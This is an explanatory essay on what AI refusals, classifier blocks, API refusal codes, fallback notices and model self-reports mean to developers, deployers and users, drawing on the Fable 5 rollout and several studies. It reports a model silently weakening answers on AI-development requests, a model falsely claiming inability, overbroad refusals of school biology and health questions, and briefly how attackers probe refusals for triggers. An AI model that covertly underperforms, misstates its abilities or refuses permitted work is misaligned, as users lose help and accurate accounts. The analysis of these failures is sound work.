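# Do AI refusals, safety flags and warnings mean the same thing to developers, deployers and users?

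## The signals, the people who read them, and what an agreed meaning is

Systems built on large language models refuse some requests, hand others to a weaker model, and add warnings or statements of uncertainty. Each of these outputs is a signal from which a reader should be able to learn that the system held back, was uncertain or detected something. The company that trained the model, the firms that build products on it and the people who type the requests all read these signals, but they do not always interpret them the same way.

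On 1 July 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, restored public access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a suspension of nearly three weeks. Almost at once, NDTV Profit (2026) reported, users began posting screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to refuse school biology questions, such as how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly or what mitochondria are. The notice they received began "Fable's safeguards flagged this message" and added that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might catch safe work. Anthropic meant roughly that the question was very probably harmless but that it was blocking nearly all of biology for the time being, as it later explained at length in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some users took the notice to mean that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model (deliberately weakened it) or that the product was useless, and some threatened to cancel.

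These posts don't necessarily show that users misunderstood the notice, since a person can understand it and still be furious. "Nerfed" is accurate in that Anthropic did limit the model deliberately, but interpretations differ on why. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* recounts that some users had already decided in June that the best models would go to wealthy organisations and everyone else would get watered-down ones. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), the writer suspected that Anthropic had turned up its guardrails to placate the US government. That guess fits cybersecurity, where Anthropic added a classifier after the government restricted the model on 12 June, but not biology, where the broad blocks were in place at the launch on 9 June. Anthropic cited the complaints as a sign of how strong its safeguards were.

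### Who sees what

The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its safeguards, and it knows the rules behind them. Anthropic, for example, screens Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies, and trained its biology classifier using a written set of rules about which content to allow. The developer also has the classifier's output for a given request and chooses the threshold for blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

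Even the developer does not see what the person wants. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had shut the accounts of several researchers who had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Anthropic still could not determine whether they meant harm.

A deployer is a person or firm that builds a product on a developer's model, usually through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Software documentation often calls deployers "developers" too. When a classifier stops a request, the deployer's program receives a structured response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response with a stop_reason field set to "refusal", a category such as "bio" or "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. The category and explanation can both be empty. The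 documented response has no field for a score, the rule, or the words that triggered the classifier.

The user types the request and sees only what the deployer chooses to display. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* offers sample code that a deployer can copy. A comment in that code, written for the programmer, reads "Claude declined to respond", and the next line prints a message for the user, "Claude was unable to process this request". The message presents a decision as an inability, so a user who concludes that the system broke down has read it correctly.

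In Anthropic's own apps, the developer is also the deployer, and the user learns more. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

### The kinds of signal

| Signal | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A refusal that the model writes itself, in ordinary text, because of its training or instructions | "I'd rather not write this story." |
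| Classifier block | A stop by a separate program that screens requests or replies | A screening program halts a question about caterpillars before the model answers |
| Refusal code | A machine-readable field in an API response, which records that the system declined and sometimes why | stop_reason "refusal", category "bio" |
| Safety flag | A label or score that marks a text, conversation or account as possibly harmful | A mark on an account after a run of virology requests |
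| Fallback notice | A message that a different, usually less capable, model has answered | A label naming Opus 4.8 on a reply the user requested from Fable 5 |
| Warning | A message that content may be wrong or harmful | "This answer may contain errors. Check important facts." |
| Self-report | A model's statement about its own confidence, conduct or reasons | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1850." |

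One event can produce several of these signals, so that each party reasons from a different one. When Fable 5's classifier stops a biology question, the developer sees a classifier block, the deployer may receive a refusal code, and the user may get a fallback notice or, if the deployer prefers, a bland apology.

Users can also easily confuse the two sorts of refusal. Training a model to decline and screening it with a classifier are separate defences, and Anthropic describes them separately. But it acknowledges in the same post that users experience the safety margin as "a model refusing to respond". Users may therefore understandably blame the model's character for a classifier block.

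Some limits come with no signal. At launch, Fable 5 quietly weakened its answers to certain requests about building AI models (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make that limit visible. Willison welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

### How a signal can fail

A signal may not track any one cause. A signal tracks a cause if it appears when the cause is present and doesn't appear when the cause is absent. The fallback notice did badly on this test in June. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, entered 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines, once each, in the first days after launch. Fable 5 sent 243 of them (48.6%) to its fallback model. The rate was 88.9% for cancer questions and zero for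 questions about treatment. The rates were highest for questions containing words such as "survive" (95%) and "cancer" (90%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 218 of the 243, which is some evidence that the questions were ordinary.

The researchers conclude that the fallback tracked disease vocabulary and the framing of the question, not unsafe intent. It did not track the subject closely either. Anthropic had set out to block almost all biology, but slightly more than half of these health questions got through. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. A fallback notice in September therefore had a narrower set of causes than one in July, but users could not tell this from the notice.

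An AI's self-report can likewise fail to match what caused it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States a series of 18 prepared AI responses, some of them refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either too little information or conflicting information. The researchers had assigned these reasons themselves, and the questions all had known answers. They caution against treating the reasons as verified reports of a model's internal state. Even so, when refusals were rare, participants were more satisfied with the ones that gave a reason.

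Readers may also draw different conclusions from a signal, whether or not it tracks anything. The arguments over Fable 5 are one example, and Nahar and colleagues measured another. Participants whose system refused two or four times out of 18 rated its other answers no more accurate than did participants whose system never refused. They took a refusal as doubt about one question, not as a sign of a more careful system, so refusals did not earn the other answers the extra trust a designer might hope for. These refusals concerned factual uncertainty, so the finding applies to safety notices only by analogy.

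Sometimes readers are given different wording for the same signal. For a "cyber" refusal, Anthropic's example explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Fable 5, documents the same code with an explanation that mentions "violative cyber content". The first describes the request as risky, while the second implies that it broke a rule.

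When developer, deployer and user draw the same conclusion from a signal, they have a shared reading. This is not quite an agreed meaning, because they may not know that they agree. For example, a biology teacher might read the July notice just as Anthropic meant it, as saying that her question is probably harmless and was blocked as a precaution. She does not know that Anthropic sees her question that way, and the word "flagged" worries her. Anthropic advises that editing a message before retrying often helps, but she has also heard that it closes the accounts of people who disguise the purpose of their biology work. She cannot tell whether rewording a question about cell division would count as an edit or a disguise. The real cases involved far more than rewording (one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically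 generated account), and Anthropic would very likely not mind. She cannot be sure of that, so she drops the question.

She lacks common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, a sequence that game theorists have defined formally. The meaning of a red traffic light is common knowledge. Drivers know that red means stop, and pedestrians know that drivers know this and rely on it when they step into the road. A signal has an agreed meaning when its readers share a reading of it and that reading is common knowledge among them.

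Agreement does not make a signal accurate. If everyone took a "bio" refusal as proof of a dangerous request, and everyone knew that everyone did, the code would have an agreed meaning, but it would still be wrong about the caterpillar request, which was not dangerous. A signal can also follow its cause closely even though half its readers don't know what the cause is.

### What hangs on the reading

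A user who meets a refusal rephrases, tries again or gives up, and the sensible choice depends on which signal it was. The Android Authority writer asked Claude for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. The model refused in its own words and kept refusing when the writer argued. When the writer ran the same prompts in a new conversation, the model complied without comment. This single anecdote suggests that a second attempt is worth making after a trained refusal. After a classifier block, an identical attempt will probably fail again, and editing may work better. But the user may edit the wrong text, because the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, and the block may have been triggered by words the user never typed.

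A deployer has to decide in advance how its program will respond, so any misreading is repeated on every request. Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as a normal response with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. A program that checks only for errors will log a success and may show the user an empty reply. A program that treats the refusal as a temporary error will send the request back to the same model and most likely get another refusal. Under the billing rules of September 2026, the deployer will pay for each refusal in the "bio" category, even though the model wrote nothing. Sending the request to a different Claude model usually gets an answer.

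Evaluators, the organisations that test models and publish scores, perhaps have the most awkward choice about how to count a refusal, because other people rely on their interpretation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a fallback model answered whatever Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Both scores are valid, but reading the lower one as a measure of what the model knows about science mistakes refusal for ignorance. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice moved the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the effect was concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers cover.

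A claim from BridgeMind, a benchmark group, raises a similar doubt. The group reran its coding tests after the July return, and the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed fallbacks to Opus 4.8 and said, "This is not the model that got banned." Nobody has independently verified the figures. If fallbacks do explain the drop, either Opus 4.8 is very poor at those tests or some of the blocked tasks were scored as failures, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

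## What causes a refusal, and what the refusal says about its cause

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" can have at least six causes. The model may lack a tool or permission, as when someone asks it to search an email account that isn't connected. It may lack the knowledge because an event happened after its training or nobody wrote the fact down. The developer may have a policy against the request. The deployer may have told the model to stick to one subject, so a bank's assistant turns away a question about pasta. The model may judge, without applying a specific rule, that an answer would do harm. Or it may mistake a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process (stop a running program), for a question about violence.

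The user's best next step depends on what caused the refusal. She may need to connect an account, look the fact up elsewhere, try another company's product, explain why she wants the answer, or reword the question. She can learn little about the cause from "I can't", because English uses "can't" for both inability and prohibition. For example, a driver might say "I can't park here" because the car is too long for the space or because a sign prohibits parking.

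The causes also overlap. A developer's policy reaches a trained refusal largely through training, which also shapes what the model treats as harmful, so there may be no clear answer to whether policy or judgement produced a given refusal. A misreading, meanwhile, never produces a refusal by itself. The model that misreads the programmer's question refuses it as violent, which would be a good reason if the reading were right. A model will therefore hardly ever say that it refused because it misread the question, since a model that could tell would have answered it.

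### What the words mean when they are always the same

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 38 of them, always in the same words. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the request really was | Requests | Refused | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10 | 9 | 24% |
| Beyond the model's ability | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| Ordinary | 950 | 19 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 38 | 100% |

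The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule. The share of refusals that have a given cause is the chance of a refusal given that cause, multiplied by the share of requests with that cause and divided by the overall refusal rate. For prohibited requests, that is 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.038, or 24%.

This safeguard stops 90% of prohibited requests and wrongly refuses only 2% of ordinary ones, but half of its refusals are mistakes because ordinary requests outnumber prohibited ones by 95 to 1. The model also answered 30 requests in the table that were beyond its ability, presumably badly, so the lack of a refusal is poor evidence that the model could do the task.

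These percentages depend heavily on who is sending the requests. Suppose a safety team at the developer tested the same model with a higher share of prohibited requests: 100 prohibited, 40 beyond the model's ability and 860 ordinary. At the same refusal rates, the model would refuse about 117 requests, and 77% of those would be prohibited ones. The safety team can therefore correctly learn from experience that a refusal usually means a prohibited request, while the public can correctly learn that it usually doesn't.

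A stated reason can help. Suppose the model now adds an honest reason to each of the original 38 refusals. In the 10 cases where it was unable to comply, it says so, and the user can rely on that completely. In the other 28, it says that the request looked harmful. Only 9 of those requests (32%) were prohibited, and the other 19 refusals (68%) were mistakes. The reason is honest even in those 19 cases, because the model did think the request was harmful. To tell the mistaken refusals from the correct ones, the user needs to know what the model thought she was asking. If the model said "This looks like a question about hurting someone", the programmer would spot the error at once.

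False reasons can be worse than none. If a model cites harm in all 38 refusals, the true proportions are still 24%, 26% and 50%, but a trusting reader will believe that every request was dangerous. Or suppose the model gives inability as the reason in the 10 cases where that is true and in 10 of the other 28, perhaps because it sounds more polite. Half the users who believe it will then try to fix a connection that was never broken, whereas users given no reason would at least know that they didn't know the cause.

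### The reasons that models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, counted the reasons that models give. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies. They took 132 of the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for studying refusals, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe, and these covered 14 categories of harm. The count of 16 includes four models twice, once with a reasoning mode and once without.

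Their taxonomy has three layers. Layer 0 records what the model did: complied fully, complied partly or did not comply. The test is conduct, so a reply that announces a refusal and then supplies the answer counts as compliance. Only replies that did not comply go on to the other layers. Layer 1 records the reason, which can be one of four:

- none at all, which the researchers call a "bare" refusal
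- capacity, meaning a claimed lack of tools, knowledge, a body or feelings
- policy, meaning the model's own rules or training guidelines
- ethics, meaning that the request is harmful, improper or illegal

Layer 2 records how a refusal is expressed. A refusal is either explicit or implicit, and it may have any of eleven further features, such as an apology, a hedge, sympathy, a condemnation of the request or an offer of an alternative.

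Li and colleagues give "I can't help with that" as an example of a bare refusal. Adding "As an AI" doesn't change the label, because they don't count a mention of the model's nature as a reason. When a reply gives several reasons, the coder picks the one closest to the words of refusal. A reason counts as policy if it places responsibility on the model's rules, as in "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that", and as ethics if it places responsibility on the request, for example by calling it degrading. Li and colleagues accept that the two categories overlap in practice, since human ethical values shape the policies.

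Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 replies. They agreed perfectly on Layers 0 and 1, with a Cohen's kappa of 1.000 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum), and their average kappa on Layer 2 was 0.953. They had already refined the codebook over three rounds of practice, discussing their disagreements after each one, so coders new to it might agree less.

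GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then labelled the full set. On the 100 replies with human labels, it matched the humans on the action in 95 cases (kappa 0.857) and on the reason in 72 of the 77 refusals (kappa 0.860). It did worse on some finer features, such as "normative suggestion", where a reply proposes a morally better alternative (kappa 0.585). A second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed well with GPT-5.5 about reasons (0.863) but poorly about normative suggestions (0.408). The counts of reasons are therefore more reliable than the counts of some stylistic features.

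The models complied with 21% of the prompts, fully or partly, and refused 77% in their own words. In 58 cases, most of the remainder, the provider's safety filter stopped the request and the model wrote nothing, so there was no reason to code. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their 2,461 written refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and claimed inability in 1%. The models differ a great deal, as a selection of them shows.

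| Model | Refusals | No reason | Inability | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 9% | 1% | 3% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 5% | 0% | 21% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 68% | 1% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 18% | 1% | 6% | 75% |
| All 16 | 2,461 | 23% | 1% | 6% | 70% |

(Percentages are rounded, and the models are in their standard mode.)

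The two OpenAI rows are the most informative. GPT-4o almost never gave a reason for refusing, while GPT-5.3, a later model, nearly always condemned the request on ethical grounds. OpenAI presumably already considered violent crime wrong when it trained GPT-4o, so the newer model more likely learned to attach a reason to much the same refusals, although its way of deciding may have changed too. A user who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 would start seeing moral explanations and might well conclude that the rules had changed.

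Li and colleagues measured what reason each reply contains, and the coders' perfect agreement on this doesn't show what made the model refuse. Two people can agree that the writer of a letter pleads illness without knowing whether the writer was ill. An ethical reason and a policy reason might even have the same history. The developer may have written a rule and trained the model on it, and the result might then appear as the model's own moral view in one reply and as a guideline in another.

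A second limit is that all 200 prompts were labelled "unsafe", so the set is even more skewed towards harmful requests than the safety team's mix in the example. An ethical reason was probably fair for most of them, but some were more debatable. Models refused 95% of prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those asking for specialised advice. The study can't show what reason a model gives when it wrongly refuses a school biology question. The 1% figure for inability also can't show how often models give that reason in everyday use, since few of these prompts would have needed a tool the model lacked.

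### Moral language

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, studied the language chatbots use when they refuse "unsafe" requests. The study was a discourse analysis of a collection of refusals, using appraisal, a linguistic framework for describing how wording expresses approval and disapproval. The refusals began apologetically, then made the issue seem more morally serious by advising users about what is "important" or "not appropriate".

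Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of refusals by those released in early 2026. Moral judgment remained common, and in 13 of the 16 models, between 55% and 91% of refusals explicitly presented the request or its purpose as wrong. The exceptions were GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which mostly refused without giving a reason.

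The wording "That would be inappropriate" attributes the refusal to the request and leaves out the company that decided what is appropriate. This is unobjectionable when someone asks for help planning a murder. But a person whose harmless question was misread gets the same sentence, which implies that she asked for something wrong when the error was the model's. None of the 16 models softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this", though on prompts this harmful their certainty was mostly warranted. The study didn't test ordinary questions, but if models are equally firm with those, they sound far too certain, given that half of all refusals might be mistakes.

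Some refusals also suggest why the user made the request. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues coded this reply as sympathy but point out that it also treats the request as a symptom. The same request could have come from a novelist, and in this case it came from a researcher testing refusals. Li and colleagues did not test how people react to such replies.

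### Claims of inability

Inability is the easiest reason for users to accept, because arguing won't give the model a tool it lacks. A deployer can present a model's refusal as inability, as the sample code described earlier does by turning "declined" into "unable". Lee (2025) argues in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* that models themselves also claim inability in areas where they are able.

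The evidence is a single 86-turn conversation with one model. Lee sorted the model's replies into three kinds: normal performance; functional refusal, in which the model calls a feasible task "not available" or impossible; and "meta-narrative", in which it talks about its own role and limits. The model readily analysed outside companies, institutions and fictional organisations, but when asked about its own provider or that provider's internal policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. Meta-narrative tended to appear in the same sensitive areas as the refusals.

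Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, the psychological finding that people and animals exposed to repeated harm they can't control may stop trying to avoid it even when they could succeed. The supposed parallel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding replies people prefer. If replies in a sensitive area keep earning low rewards, the model may come to respond with claims of inability instead of answers it could give.

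Lee also puts this into a formula. Let *A* be the pressure on the model to be cautious and *C* its competence at the task. The gap between them is *G* = *A* − *C*, and the tendency to refuse is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βG))

where β sets how sharply the tendency responds to the gap. With invented values of *A* = 3, *C* = 1 and β = 1, the tendency is 88%. Swap *A* and *C* and it falls to 12%. But nobody can read *A* or *C* off the model. Lee is clear that they are "interpretive coordinates" inferred from the conversation and the replies, not quantities inside the system. That makes the formula close to circular as an explanation, because the refusal is itself part of the evidence that pressure exceeded competence. It is better taken as a compact description.

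Whether the model could have done the task it refused depends on whether the two tasks were comparable. Judging a rival's published policy takes much the same work as judging the provider's published policy, so a model that does the first and claims to be incapable of the second has given a false reason. But if the question was about the provider's *internal* policies, "I would need internal documents" might be true. A fairer test would give the model identical documents, change only the company's name, and repeat the exercise many times with several models. One dialogue can't do this, and in a dialogue that long, the earlier refusals may also have influenced the later ones.

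Lee presents a case study and disclaims any finding about causes, other models or other users, allowing that the pattern could come from safety concerns, liability or an accident of training. In the background section, however, Lee interprets the refusals as a sign of training by reward rather than a lack of knowledge, which the evidence doesn't establish. The case is a plausible example of a false claim of inability, the worst line in the invented example above, but it doesn't show how common such claims are.

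### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version is based on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and under it models should be transparent about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that an August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both revisions are directly relevant to two of the six causes, lack of ability and lack of knowledge. If a model claimed it could not do something it could do, that would be hard to reconcile with either revision.

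The main change to refusals on safety grounds came in September 2025, when OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completion. The model gives whatever help it safely can and leaves out the harmful details, where before it might have refused the whole request. OpenAI expected the change to make replies around safety boundaries more transparent and more helpful. It may also make refusals slightly harder to recognise, since a partial answer is less obviously a refusal than "no".

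OpenAI also intended the "Stay in bounds" chapter of its February 2025 Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse a user or a deployer. A user can look these reasons up, but she still can't tell which of them applied to her. The chapter also doesn't list mistakes, because OpenAI doesn't intend them.

The deployer's instructions are the cause most likely to go unmentioned. The September 2025 update also clarified how models should treat the confidentiality of system and developer messages, the instructions that OpenAI and deployers give a model and that users normally don't see. A model that has to keep an instruction confidential can't easily cite it as the reason for a refusal. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages deployers to follow OpenAI's principles on customising models but doesn't require them to, and it presents OpenAI's own consumer products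 as the place where users can always have a transparent experience. The pasta question might therefore get a clear answer in ChatGPT and an unexplained "I can't help with that" from the bank.

It is doubtful how much any of this reveals about a particular refusal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave that way. The company repeated the caution in October, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the October text similar in substance to the previous one. How much to disclose in a refusal is often a difficult case, and his main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

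Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever a deployer has instructed, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It does not always have to tell them why. It also should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending that this is its best work. When a refusal follows these rules, the user can reliably tell that the model has declined, but may not be able to rule out any of the six causes.

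### Should a refusal give its reason?

The main argument for withholding the reason for a refusal is that a precise reason shows attackers what to change. Suppose that one of 16 phrases in a request causes the refusal (the numbers are invented, and real systems weigh phrases together). If the refusal names the phrase, the attacker needs no further attempts to find it. If it doesn't, he can find it in four attempts by testing half of the remaining phrases each time. A reason can also be dangerous in itself if it confirms which ingredient of a recipe matters. Li and colleagues recognise a mild version of this risk in their own work, since a detailed account of how models refuse could help adversaries. They therefore analyse how refusals are presented and leave out how the safety systems work.

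Four attempts are not many, so withholding the reason for a refusal mostly just delays an attacker. The delay can still be useful if the developer watches for people who send one variant after another. But an honest user who gets no reason will also send variants, having no better option, and will look much like the attacker. This makes attackers harder to spot, and it leaves people like the biology teacher afraid that rewording a question will count against them.

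Withholding the reason for a refusal also mostly hurts people who did nothing wrong. In the invented example, 29 of the 38 refused requests were not prohibited. These numbers aren't decisive, because one successful attack with a biological weapon would do more harm than frustrating any number of programmers, but they do suggest treating different refusals differently. Where the possible harm is extreme, there is a good argument for keeping the trigger secret, although giving the general kind of reason reveals much less. An attacker who asks about weapons and is told that the model declined for safety reasons learns almost nothing. The security argument barely applies when the cause is a missing tool or a deployer's choice of subject. The bank's assistant, for example, could say that it only answers questions about banking without helping an attacker.

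## What refusal codes tell deployers

Software can't easily interpret a refusal written in English, so the large developers also return refusal codes for deployers whose programs have to retry, log or explain refusals. In principle, these codes could show which of several causes lies behind an "I can't". But each developer codes only some of its refusals, and even within one company the same word can mean two things.

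### One request, declined by three developers

Suppose a student using a study app asks how a computer worm spreads, and the developer's system declines to answer. (The request is invented, but the fields come from the developers' documentation.)

If the app runs on a Claude model with safety classifiers, the deployer's program gets the successful response described earlier, with stop_reason set to "refusal". In Anthropic's example, the content field is an empty list, and a stop_details block holds the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. The usage field shows 412 input tokens (the small units of text that models process) and no output tokens, so the model wrote nothing. A classifier can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells deployers to discard the unfinished text, but an app that displays words as they arrive will already have shown some of it to the student.

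Google offers its Gemini models through two interfaces that handle refusals differently. In the newer one, the Interactions API, a refused request fails with HTTP 400, the web's status for a bad request. Google's *Safety settings* lists four codes for why. Three of them ("jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist") mean Google blocked the input. The fourth, "safety", means a filter blocked either the input or the model's reply, without indicating which. Google's example message for "safety" ends "Please modify your input and retry", which is poor advice if the student's question was fine and the reply triggered the filter.

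The other interface, Vertex AI, is for business customers. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, it returns a blockReason for a blocked prompt and a finishReason for a blocked reply. For the student's question, the finishReason might be "SAFETY", which in Vertex AI refers only to replies, and a list of ratings would mark dangerous content as the blocked category. Google also empties the field that would have held the reply's text. "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" is far more serious, since it usually means child sexual abuse material. "OTHER" covers all remaining reasons. Google notes beside it that the interface doesn't support every language, so a deployer who gets "OTHER" may have hit a language limit rather than a safety rule.

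Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent models, so a deployer who receives the code "safety" has probably switched one on. The code then reflects the deployer's own threshold as much as Google's assessment of the request.

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a "refusal" field beside the ordinary "content" field. It holds the text of the refusal, with no category, and is null (empty) when OpenAI doesn't use it. OpenAI added the field for structured outputs, where the deployer requires every reply to fit a fixed format, or schema, such as a date and a list of names. A refusal wouldn't fit that format, so it needs a separate field. A finish_reason of "content_filter" marks a reply that OpenAI cut short because it included restricted content. OpenAI's guide attributes the refusal field to the model in its main text but to "the OpenAI safety system" in a comment in its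 sample code, so a deployer can't be sure whether the field marks a trained refusal, a classifier block or both.

| Interface | What the program receives | Where the reason appears | Possible reasons | Version of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages API | Successful response (HTTP 200) | stop_details | Five categories, or null | November 2026 |
| Google, Interactions API | Error (HTTP 400) | Error code | safety, jailbreak, prohibited_content, blocklist | October 2026 |
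| Google, Vertex AI | Response without the text | blockReason or finishReason | SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT, OTHER and several more | June 2026 |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Ordinary response | refusal field or finish_reason | Free text, or content_filter | August 2026 |

The guides are undated, so the last column gives the month each version was online. A program that checks only for errors will catch refusals from Google's newer interface but miss Anthropic's.

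OpenAI also runs checks outside the model that can return errors. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the meaning of the error code "cyber_policy" depends on the deployer's contract. For most organisations, it means that suspicious activity in their traffic passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model, so the student's question may not have caused the error. Under a zero-data-retention contract, which limits what OpenAI stores, the same code can also mean that this request looked suspicious. If the deployer doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of one person's activity.

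Deployers can misread another code because of its name. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. When the monitor stops an agent, the deployer gets HTTP 403 and the code "misalignment_policy_violation". But OpenAI states that a flag does not establish that the user violated a policy or that the agent disobeyed its instructions. It means only that someone should review what the agent did. An employee who sees "policy_violation" in a log and hasn't read the guide will very likely assume that somebody broke a rule.

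### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic's codes are the most detailed of the three about why a classifier stopped a request.

| Category | What Anthropic means by it | Harmless work that can trigger it | Charge if the model wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | The request could enable cyber harm, such as malware | Benign cybersecurity work | No |
| bio | An answer could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by describing dangerous lab methods | Useful research in the life sciences | Yes |
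| frontier_llm | The request could help develop competing AI models | Benign machine learning work | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | The request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply | None listed | Yes |
| general_harms | The request falls under another part of the usage policy | Benign work | No |
| null | The refusal matches no named category | None listed | No |

A message such as "This request may be unsafe" doesn't suit two of the categories. Anthropic restricts help with competing models under its commercial terms, so a "frontier_llm" refusal can protect Anthropic's business when nobody is in danger. A "reasoning_extraction" refusal usually comes from the deployer's own prompt. For example, if a deployer asks for every answer in a form that includes a box labelled "reasoning", that form can trigger the classifier even when the user asks an ordinary question.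 Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells deployers to change the prompt.

Deployers can also cause refusals less directly. In its advice on the filters for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warned that long system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions to the model) with complicated conditions may resemble attempts to hide something. If a deployer counts refusals as evidence of how its users behave, its own system prompt may have caused some of them.

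A null category is a normal, permanent value that Anthropic won't fill in later. The explanation is then null too, so the deployer learns only that a classifier declined the request. When there is an explanation, Anthropic tells deployers to display it and not to have programs search it for particular words, because the wording can change. A program that looks for "cyber harm" would stop recognising cyber refusals if Anthropic rewrote the sentence, even though the policy was the same.

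The caveats about benign work are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a separate guide to the same code, describes classifiers that detect content that "violates Anthropic's policies". A deployer who has read only that guide could reasonably tell the student that she broke a rule, while one who has read the category table would tell her that her question resembled something dangerous and may well have been harmless.

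The refusal may not concern the student's latest message. After a refusal, Anthropic's API will keep refusing until the deployer removes or rewords the message that caused it, or clears the conversation. If the app skips this step and the student changes the subject to her history essay, she will get another refusal and may think the essay caused it.

### What the charges imply

When a model refuses before writing anything, Anthropic bills for the refusal in three categories and waives the charge for others. It says that charging makes it more expensive to attack the safeguards at scale, since someone who sends thousands of variants of a request pays for each one. It also says the three billed categories are those in which it measures "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026".

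This implies that Anthropic is more confident in its "bio" refusals than in its "cyber" ones. The rule is somewhat credible because customers would complain if the company charged them for its own mistakes. Deployers can use it to roughly rank the categories, which they couldn't do from the descriptions alone.

It is weaker evidence about any single refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one month the classifiers make 100 bio refusals, 60 of them mistaken, and 2,000 cyber refusals, 600 of them mistaken. Bio has a much lower volume of false positives, but a bio refusal is twice as likely to be a mistake (60% against 30%). Anthropic also mentions false positive *rates* in the same guide, so it may have measured more than volume. But even a low rate wouldn't show that a particular refusal was correct. In the earlier example, a 2% error rate on ordinary requests still made half of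 all refusals mistakes. A deployer who pays for a bio refusal therefore shouldn't treat the charge as proof that the user meant harm.

Deployers can learn something from the charge only when the model wrote nothing. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic bills for the input and the text written so far in every category, including those with more false positives. Anthropic may also change which categories it bills for as it refines the classifiers.

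### Refusals without a code

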